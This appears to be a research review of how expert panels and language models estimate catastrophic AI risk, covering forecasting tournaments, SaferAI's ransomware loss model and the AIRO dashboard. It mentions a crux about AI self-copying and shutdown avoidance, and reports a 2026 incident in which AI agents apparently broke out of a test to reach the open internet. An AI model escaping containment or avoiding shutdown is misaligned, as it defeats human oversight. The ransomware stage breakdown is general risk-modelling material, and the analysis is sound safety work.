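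The extreme definition accounts for only some of this gap. The institute also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 1% and 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from 167 to 32, but the difference in percentage points grew. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

### The search for questions that would change minds

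The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations would raise their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if several more years passed without such a finding.

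To judge a possible crux, each participant gives a probability that the answer will be yes and says what their risk estimate would be after each answer. These numbers have to satisfy

current estimate = P(yes) × estimate after yes + P(no) × estimate after no

In an invented example, a concerned participant sees a 50% chance of a yes and would move from 20% to 23% after a yes or to 17% after a no. A sceptic sees a 10% chance of a yes and would move from 0.12% to 0.66% after a yes or to 0.06% after a no. Their estimates start 19.9 percentage points apart. A no would narrow the gap to 16.9 points, but a yes would widen it to 22.3, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise more than fivefold.

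The real questions did little better. One of the best cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

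The 5% figure is small partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic who moved from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold, and perhaps changed their view of what governments should do, but would have closed only about one point of a 20-point gap. The formula also limits what any question can achieve, because a concerned participant who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average would have to lower it now to be consistent.

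Some of the demonstrations that sceptics asked for may have since begun to appear. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. This resembles the evidence sceptics wanted, but it does not settle the crux about self-copying and avoiding shutdown. Neither the 2023 estimates nor those in the two 2026 publications can reflect the incident, since LEAP's survey closed on 10 June.

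### Recruitment and shared sources

Saeri and colleagues deliberately chose specialists in AI risk. They invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public self-nomination form or the researchers' professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about their own subject.

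LEAP recruits AI experts more broadly. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute says it usually studies risk in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know the risk model in detail. Neither panel's estimates are neutral, since LEAP's members may have thought less about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and specialists may have chosen their field because they already believed one was likely.

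Social ties also matter. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The concerned group in 2023 came through referrals from the movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants seem to have recognized their peers' influence, because one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

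People who read the same papers and discuss them with the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities would be worth about five. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the mean, which makes no allowance for an error that most of the experts share.

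The overlap includes people who build risk models. Malcolm Murray, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman have all published work on quantitative models of AI risk, and they are among the Delphi study's 188 authors, many of whom also served as its experts. If one of their models gave a result similar to the panel's, that agreement would be weaker confirmation than agreement between people who had never worked together.

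### Different starting points

The sceptical and concerned participants in 2023 agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by that year, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

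The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The longer period was not the only reason the estimates were closer, because this question also covered a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics did not think AI was safe, but they spread the danger over centuries, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100.

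The institute attributes part of the remaining disagreement to broader views of history. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden human extinction is unlikely. The concerned group looked instead at what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The groups chose different reference classes, and no one can test which fits AI until much more capable systems exist.

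The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this means. One thought it was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record should count heavily against it. He added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe the arguments for AI risk, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. A third reader asked whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If it does not, it may be making an unjustified exception for AI.

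The two groups may also disagree about whether catastrophe or safety depends on many things happening. The concerned participants began the summary of their own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. According to one reader, the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned view. If a catastrophe needs ten independent things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If safety needs ten independent things to go right and each has a 98% chance, the probability that at least one fails is 18%. These examples are invented, but their results are close to the two groups' actual estimates, so a modeller's choice of structure may favour one group's view before any expert gives a number.

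### Using an estimate with two peaks

When a panel splits into two camps, the usual ways of combining its answers fail. If the sceptics all answer 0.12% and the concerned experts all answer 20%, the mean of the two answers is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%, neither of which matches what either camp believes. The median is worse because it can depend on a single panellist. With 12 sceptics and 11 concerned experts, the median is 0.12%, and replacing one sceptic with a concerned expert changes it to 20%.

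The institute also chose each side's share of the panel. It recruited 11 people per side to study their disagreement, so the even split doesn't reflect how common each view is among experts. The mean would be 4.1% if 80% of the panel were sceptics and 16% if 80% were concerned. A mixture of distributions would keep both peaks visible, but their heights would still depend on whom the institute invited.

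Knowing which parameters cause the split helps the modeller. In 2023, both groups gave about a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100, so a model could use one distribution for that step. According to the institute, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. For these parameters, the modeller can run the model once with each group's values and report both results.

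Sometimes both results support the same decision. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.05%. Both camps' estimates are higher than that, so the disagreement makes no difference. If the precaution is worth its cost only above 5%, the camps disagree, and the decision depends on how much weight w the decision-maker gives to the concerned camp:

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12% = 5%

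This gives a w of about 0.25. The decision-maker then has to judge whether the concerned camp has at least a one-in-four chance of being right, which people can debate openly. Using the average of 10% would have settled that question by giving the camp a weight of one-half, which came from how the institute filled its two groups.

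## A cyberattack model built on a panel of nine experts

Ransomware modellers can draw on a steady supply of past cases, which modellers of human extinction lack. In December 2025 SaferAI, the research organisation where Malcolm Murray works, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which presents nine models that start from such cases and estimate how AI changes the losses. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company, human experts judged AI's effect on each factor. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts.

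Each model starts from a baseline without AI and divides the attack into broad stages. Benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty represent levels of AI capability. Experts estimate each factor at each level, and a simulation combines their answers into an estimate of annual loss.

The human experts judged one narrow scenario. A criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million rents ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. The group targets companies with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing system. It copies the company's data, locks the originals and demands payment, hoping for about $100,000.

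### The baseline

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so SaferAI estimated one. It assumed that 700 individuals and gangs rent ransomware, and that 200 of these are groups of about ten people. It then assumed that 40% of these groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those remaining get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to ten, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. Sources disagreed widely on how many criminals both steal and lock data, and SaferAI chose 40% because it was the easiest figure to apply. Using 80% would have doubled both the number of groups and the expected loss.

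For the number of attempts, SaferAI worked out three figures:

- Six members of the group, at about five person-days per attempt, could in theory make six attempts a week. SaferAI halved this to allow for inefficiency, which gives about 150 a year.
- Court cases and reports on criminal groups suggest three or four successful attacks per person a year. With a 10% success rate, a group of ten would need about 350 attempts.
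- A group that wants one paid ransom a month would need 400 attempts if 10% succeed and 30% of those victims pay.

SaferAI settled on 200, with a 90% range of 75 to 500. For the stages of the attack it combined published statistics with its own judgement, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the values:

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | 90% range | Did the panel estimate AI's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
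| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | Yes |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | Yes |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Yes |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% | No |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Yes |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% | No |
| Keeping contact with the machines | 90% | 80–100% | No |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | No |
| Locking files and systems | 80% | 60–90% | Yes |
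| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% | Yes |

The first nine values multiply to 6.4%, and including payment lowers the product to 1.9%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would carry out about 128 technically successful attacks a year and collect about 38 ransoms. At $100,000 each, the ransoms total $3.8 million. The model has a separate factor for what victims spend on recovery.

The 6.4% success rate does not match the 10% assumed in two of the three estimates of attempts. Using 6.4% would raise those two estimates to about 550 and 625 attempts a year, both above the top of SaferAI's range. The number of attempts and the success rate depend on each other, because a lower success rate means criminals must have made more attempts to produce the same number of known victims. A simulation that draws them separately probably exaggerates the uncertainty about how many attacks succeed.

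### Multiplying the stages

The calculation uses the product rule:

P(attack succeeds) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

The rule is exact if the attack succeeds only when every stage does. SaferAI asked the experts to assume only that the previous stage had succeeded. If attackers can reach a stage only by completing all the earlier ones, success at the previous stage implies success at every stage before it.

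Experts can easily forget that their estimate for each stage should assume the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has two stages. Half of all companies have weak defences, which attackers beat 80% of the time at each stage, and half have strong ones, which they beat 20% of the time. The average chance of success at each stage is 50%, and an expert who answers 50% twice implies a 25% chance of passing both. But most attackers who pass the first stage are inside a weakly defended company, so their chance of passing the second is 68%, and the correct chance of passing both is 34%. Over ten stages, this kind of mistake could make attacks look much harder than they are.

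SaferAI also assumes that an attack must succeed at every stage, and that each stage either succeeds or fails. Real attacks can partly succeed. Criminals who fail to lock a company's files can still threaten to publish stolen data, and those who fail to steal data can still demand money to unlock the files. If either were enough, and the two were independent, the baseline success rate would be about 10% instead of 6.4%. The scenario excludes such attacks by definition, but SaferAI mentions a well-known group that used to lock files as well as steal data, and now increasingly just steals data. A model of the old method would show falling losses as groups like this one switched, even if their victims lost as much as before.

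### Benchmark tasks as levels of AI capability

The model represents AI by the hardest benchmark task that a system can reliably solve. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology that this makes a model more future-proof, because experts estimate the whole curve once and anyone can later look up where a new system falls on it.

SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to grade answers. It kept Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles from the earlier pilot, and BountyBench, which contains about 40 flaws in real software that companies had paid rewards for finding. Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, combined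 the rankings, and asked an expert to check a sample.

Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench covers factors that involve exploiting flaws in working systems, such as getting into the network. Cybench covers those that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, such as spreading to other machines.

Real AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so SaferAI had to convert their results. The best system it found on BountyBench had solved five tasks, with difficulty ranks of 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. An expert who relies on the model's description is therefore imagining a system that performs more consistently than the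 real one.

The human panel saw only five tasks per benchmark, so SaferAI had to round again. For BountyBench it used a task that the paper ranks 13th in a worked example but 16th in its list of tasks. If 16th is right, SaferAI should have used a far easier task, ranked third, under its own rule. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 20 of the 37 puzzles in tests by its developer, Anthropic. SaferAI equated this with solving a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes, but used the nearest easier one shown to the panel, which had taken 11 minutes. The panel's results for "current" AI therefore describe a system noticeably weaker at puzzles than the best one available in late 2025.

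### What the nine experts answered

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol to estimate ten factors at five levels of capability, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The work on this single scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

SaferAI skips stages with a baseline success rate of at least 85%. This has little effect for any one stage, but attackers get through all four skipped stages only 59% of the time. If AI made success at all four certain, 1.7 times as many attacks would succeed, and the model's results would not include that increase.

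The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. SaferAI suggests that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The number of groups has no such limit, but AI can raise the 60% chance of getting into a network by at most two-thirds. Even if AI made all six stages that the panel estimated certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise about thirtyfold.

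The experts' reasons suggest another explanation. Some thought that AI would bring new criminals into the business. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, because ransomware operators vet their partners, and one operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. When considering the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could automate much of the work but disagreed about whether criminals would risk the extra attention from more attacks. A coding benchmark gives little help with these questions about how criminals behave, and a career in network security doesn't necessarily qualify someone to answer them.

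Some disagreements about the stages also depended on whose success rate the experts were estimating. Several thought AI would help the weaker groups most, which would raise the average, while others noted that those groups may carry out few of the attacks. For example, one group might make 400 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and another 40 with a 2% rate. If AI raises the weaker group's rate to 10%, the average rate per group rises from 6% to 10%, an increase of two-thirds, but the number of successful attacks rises only from about 41 to 44. An expert who averages over groups will therefore greatly overstate AI's effect in a model that multiplies the success rate by the total number of attempts.

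SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so the tendency was strong in some experts and almost absent in others. A low correlation is not necessarily a fault, because an expert with better information than the others has good reason to be confident when disagreeing with them. SaferAI acknowledges that the whole group could be far from the truth.

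Two experts gave odd answers. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline SaferAI had supplied, which taken literally means that AI would cut that factor by two-thirds. SaferAI suspects that this expert overlooked the baseline, but the expert may have thought the baseline was wrong. The other gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability, perhaps out of carelessness or perhaps after concluding that the benchmark has nothing to do with the factor. Organisers cannot tell which explanation is right from the numbers alone, so they would need to ask the experts.

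### The total and its spread

In the human-judged scenario, the expected annual loss and the uncertainty both rose with each step up in AI capability. Extremely high losses became more prominent as the tasks got harder. SaferAI reports the totals as multiples of the baseline, with a bar showing the middle half of the simulated results. The mean lies above that bar, so more than three-quarters of the results are lower than the mean. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range spans a factor of at least 85, for example from $1 million to $85 million.

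One or two experts could produce this pattern, because the simulation takes a ninth of its results from each expert. If eight experts implied that AI doubles the loss and the ninth implied that AI multiplies it by 100, the mean would be about 13 times the baseline.

SaferAI's assumptions about access and defence probably push the totals up. It assumes attackers can use everything the AI can do, because criminals have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards on leading models. If AI multiplied losses by five but only half of the attackers could get past the safeguards, losses would triple instead. SaferAI also leaves defences unchanged, arguing that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders.

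The nine experts did not also estimate the annual loss directly, so SaferAI cannot tell whether the model's structure changes the result. A direct estimate could account for more criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack, or for companies spending more on security as losses grow.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. SaferAI describes the results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack to defend first. But the experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench ones, and SaferAI does not know whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant or just because it covers a wider range of difficulty. If the wider range is the reason, AI may appear to help attackers more with getting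 into a network than with spreading through it only because the estimates for the two stages depend on different benchmarks.

### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The step from benchmark scores to attacks is the weakest part of the model. Errors in the baseline partly cancel when SaferAI compares losses with and without AI, since a wrong estimate of the number of criminal groups affects both. Errors in how the experts interpret a benchmark affect only the estimate with AI, so they do not cancel. Researchers can also correct the baseline with better incident data, but SaferAI acknowledges that no data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attackers.

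The pilot, which SaferAI published in March 2025, had already shown this problem. Starting from the 25% baseline, the experts Murray and colleagues questioned put the chance of creating and deploying malware at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all the Cybench puzzles. If nothing else changed, the number of successful attacks would be 1.2 to 1.4 times higher in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times higher in the second. The second range was wide mostly because the two discussion groups disagreed over whether puzzles reveal much about real attacks, a disagreement that more puzzles would not have settled.

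The pilot also gave experts only 15 minutes for each puzzle. On the easiest, one expert first answered 75%, saw that the other two in the group had said about 25%, and changed the answer to 30%. The December panel had weeks, and half of its tasks involved real software. Yet its experts raised the same doubt, especially about the stage at which the victim decides whether to pay. Some expected a strong AI system to find more damaging material and write more persuasive messages. Others said that payment depends on company policy, and that an AI system trained heavily on technical problems may be no better at negotiating.

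Even the smooth rise in risk with capability is weaker evidence than it looks. Some participants in the pilot said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had made them inclined to raise their estimate each time. The December panel saw all the tasks at once, and SaferAI suspects that this too may have encouraged steadily rising answers. If each expert saw only one or two levels, chosen at random, the results would show how much of the rise comes from the tasks themselves.

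A controlled trial would provide more direct evidence by comparing how often people complete a stage with and without AI. SaferAI objects that such trials are expensive, that nobody could run one on a leading state's hackers, and that they can only test existing AI systems. These are good reasons to keep some expert judgement, but a trial of one ransomware stage, using volunteers on a simulated company network, could still provide one measured point on the curve. The experts would then have to judge only how much further the success rate would rise, which requires less extrapolation than estimating success at a crime from performance on a puzzle.

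### After AI systems solve the benchmarks

SaferAI's figures for the state of the art date from October 2025. The best BountyBench result it could find was 12.5%, and it warned that the public rankings were already out of date. On Cybench, the scores of leading models had risen from about 20% early that year to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer systems have since replaced all of these, so the "current AI" results no longer reflect the latest systems. Updating them doesn't require a new panel, but it does require a list of the tasks a new system has solved, and developers often publish only an overall score.

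SaferAI also ran the model for a hypothetical system that has saturated both benchmarks, meaning it can reliably solve the hardest tasks the experts saw. The hardest Cybench task they saw ranks 38th of 42. Above this level, the risk estimate stays the same however capable the system is. A system that can only just solve these tasks gets the same estimate as one that can run a whole attack unaided.

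The saturated estimate is a minimum for more capable systems only if the score reflects real skill and defences have not improved. If a system solves the tasks because its training data included the solutions, the risk model overstates how much the system can help a criminal.

SaferAI's criteria require benchmarks that current AI has not saturated, so the mapping works only until AI saturates the benchmark. The benchmark then needs replacing, and every factor that depends on it needs new estimates. Tests on whole simulated networks would probably last longer than separate puzzles and resemble real attacks more closely, but AI would eventually saturate them too.

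Saturation gives researchers a chance to test the experts' estimates for the hardest tasks. While no system could solve those tasks, the estimates were about a hypothetical attacker. Once criminals have a system that can, researchers can use incident data to check the estimates of how many ransomware groups there are, how often they attack and how much companies of this size lose. They will still have to separate AI's effect from changes in policing, security and the criminals' own methods.

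## Language models in place of human experts

Whenever AI systems saturate a benchmark, modellers who rely on it need a new set of expert estimates. SaferAI's nine human experts made a total of 900 estimates over two rounds for a single ransomware scenario, so nine scenarios of that size would take about 8,100. Finding experts is a bigger obstacle than money, since most of those SaferAI approached declined.

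SaferAI therefore used language models to simulate experts for its other eight scenarios. Modellers can run a language model as often as they like, including whenever an assumption changes. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that the practice was new and that little evidence supported it, but many wanted researchers to find out whether it works. Jackson and colleagues mention AutoElicit, which uses language models to supply the starting distributions for statistical models. Its developers tested it on tasks such as clinical classification, where the quantities are much better defined than the number of criminals who would take up ransomware.

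### Five simulated experts and nine human ones

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five prompts, each describing a cybersecurity expert with a particular background. The prompts included the baseline value and instructions to break a benchmark task into steps, assess each step's difficulty, and then give a best guess and a range. SaferAI compared the model's estimates for the ransomware scenario with the human panel's.

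The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Close agreement was easier to reach because both panels started from the same baselines and had limited room to move. For example, if a stage has a baseline of 70% and the human panel raises it to 80%, a simulated expert that repeated the baseline would be only 12.5% too low.

For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps compound when the model multiplies its factors. Suppose the simulated experts gave half the human values for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the harm per attack, and estimates 6% lower at each of the six stages. The expected loss would then be about a twelfth of the human figure. The actual difference in total risk could also exceed a factor of ten.

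The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. This affects the total because a minority of very high results largely determined the human panel's mean. A panel without such high results will produce a lower mean, whether or not those results are right.

Some of the simulated estimates fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. The prompt stated that the attackers' AI could solve every task up to and including the one described, so a harder task should never have lowered the risk. SaferAI suggests that the language model may have responded to how relevant the task was to that stage of the attack, or that its own ranking of the tasks was wrong. Forcing the estimates to rise with difficulty would hide a sign that the simulated experts had answered a different question.

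SaferAI had tested the method beforehand, in a companion study by Otter Quarks and colleagues called *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation* (December 2025). Murray and colleagues list its four tests:

1. Can the language model predict from a puzzle's description how long the fastest human team took to solve it?
2. Do its estimates for one stage of an attack rise as the benchmark tasks get harder?
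3. Do they move in the right direction when the attacker becomes more capable or the defences change?
4. Do they follow the same trends as human experts' estimates?

Only the first test has measured answers. The second and third check for consistency, and the fourth uses human judgements that may be wrong. SaferAI concluded that the simulated experts resembled its more conservative human experts. It accepts that the simulated experts' totals may be systematically too low, which matters most for the eight scenarios that have no human panel for comparison.

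### The effect of changing the language model

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with one panel based on GPT-5.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.1. Their check is not fully independent, because Mario Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI study. Both panels' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities and differed more for quantities. But for the most capable AI, the Opus 4.1 panel estimated larger increases in quantities than the human experts did. SaferAI's low figures may therefore come from its choice of language model or prompts, so a modeller cannot correct the other eight scenarios by scaling them all up.

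Part of the gap came from an ambiguous question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and, separately, the amount paid by those who do. When asked for the amount, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of the stated amount, which counts the chance of payment twice. This error alone would make an estimate 70% too low. That matches the largest gap SaferAI reported, though this may be a coincidence. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Organisers could use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions before putting them to human experts.

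Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asked them to estimate the hidden one. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the remaining scores missed by 12 to 20. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates became almost useless, so the accuracy depended on information about those systems already in the language models. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system had outperformed every system shown, which is the case closest to estimating the effects of an AI system more capable than any so far.

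The expert descriptions in the prompts added little variety. In the first round, different simulated experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same simulated expert running on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panels exchanged anonymous summaries, the difference between experts shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between language models was still 4.4. Five simulated experts on one language model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. A modeller who used their agreement to measure uncertainty would get ranges that are much too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models instead.

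### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

SaferAI asked for the parameters of a risk model and calculated the risk from them, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute now asks language models for the probability of the catastrophe itself. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard, on 11 September. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute runs them weekly. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

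The headline result is the median of the four forecasts. The institute compares it with the human experts on its LEAP panel, who answered a similar question in May and June. Both concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | AIRO median | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The language models here gave a higher risk than the human experts, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts gave a lower one than its human panel. The models' estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was also higher, at 8.5% compared with 4.2% for the experts. Subtracting each group's figure for AI leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. These figures are medians, so subtracting them is only a rough guide, but the result suggests that the gap between the two groups' estimates is almost entirely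 about AI.

The median also hides a large disagreement between the forecasts for 2050, which ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is normally the midpoint of the middle two, so for it to be 6%, both of the other forecasts must have been at least 4.5%, leaving Opus 5 alone at the low end. If a new model that also gave 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed. Since the institute selects models by their capability scores, anyone following the dashboard needs to check whether a change in the headline figure came from new evidence or from a new set of models.

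Automation makes it easy to ask for many related forecasts. The institute had each model predict the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then assume a result at the 75th percentile of its prediction. Under that assumption, the combined forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Like the human panels' conditional forecasts, this comparison does not isolate the effect of capability on risk.

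### What ForecastBench measures

The institute's case for trusting these forecasts rests on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025. The institute announced in July 2026 that a model had probably caught up, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

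Good Judgment disputes this, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the institute compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was more cautious than the institute. It estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and predicted parity in about six months. A few leading superforecasters had told the post's author that they were no longer confident of beating AI systems.

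Even if the models have caught up, their scores on the market questions are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test and found that 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it, not even the superforecasters' median. A forecaster could therefore do very well by copying the price, which already combines many people's judgements. No comparably informative price exists for a catastrophe decades away.

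The software around a language model also affects how well it forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a tournament in autumn 2025, good software for searching and organising the work improved results as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A high score on ForecastBench therefore reflects a particular combination of model and software, and the same model may do better or worse in AIRO.

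The hardest problem is that errors in very small probabilities barely affect ForecastBench scores. These scores derive from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and the best language model in Bastani and colleagues' comparison scored 0.101. Suppose the true probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.05%. A forecast of 0.47% would be more than nine times too high but would worsen the expected score on that question by only (0.0047 − 0.0005)², or about 0.00002. A forecaster could make errors of this size on every rare event and still match the superforecasters overall.

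The questions resolved so far are also mostly short-range, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026. Results from human forecasters give little reason to expect that short-range accuracy will settle long-range disagreements. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI had differed eightfold, so at least one group was far off despite its good short-range record.

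ForecastBench is still useful for ruling out forecasters who do badly even on ordinary questions. AIRO will also provide some evidence of whether the models can forecast harm from AI, because it includes forecasts of AI-related incidents over periods as short as six months. Those incidents will be far smaller than the catastrophe in AIRO's headline forecast.

### How independent the four models are

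Agreement among the four language models in AIRO would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters, because developers train language models on much of the same public text and all four models come from just two companies. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters under the formula for panels with correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 1.2.

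The models clearly differ. Fable 5.1's forecast for 2050 must have been at least three times Opus 5's, although Anthropic made both. But comparing their forecasts can reveal only the errors that the models do not share. In another of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, models simulated experts estimating how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer, but if the human experts are right, two models from different companies made almost the same mistake.

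The models in AIRO can also find human estimates when they search the web. LEAP's 2% is on a public website, and the institute's launch post cites both LEAP and an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction. A language model could reach 6% by weighing such numbers, without adding any information about the danger. The models evidently did not just copy LEAP, since their median for 2050 is three times as high. But if AIRO and a human panel did agree, that would be weak confirmation, because one may have influenced the other. AIRO's weekly results are also public, so a model could find the previous week's forecasts unless the institute blocks them.

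The institute could test this influence far more easily than with a human panel, because it can control which search results the models see. It could run the same questions with all published risk estimates removed from those results, much as Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of AI systems. A large change in the forecasts would show that the models had relied on the published estimates. Even if the forecasts changed little, older estimates in the training data could still be affecting all four models.

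## How elicited forecasts fared against outcomes

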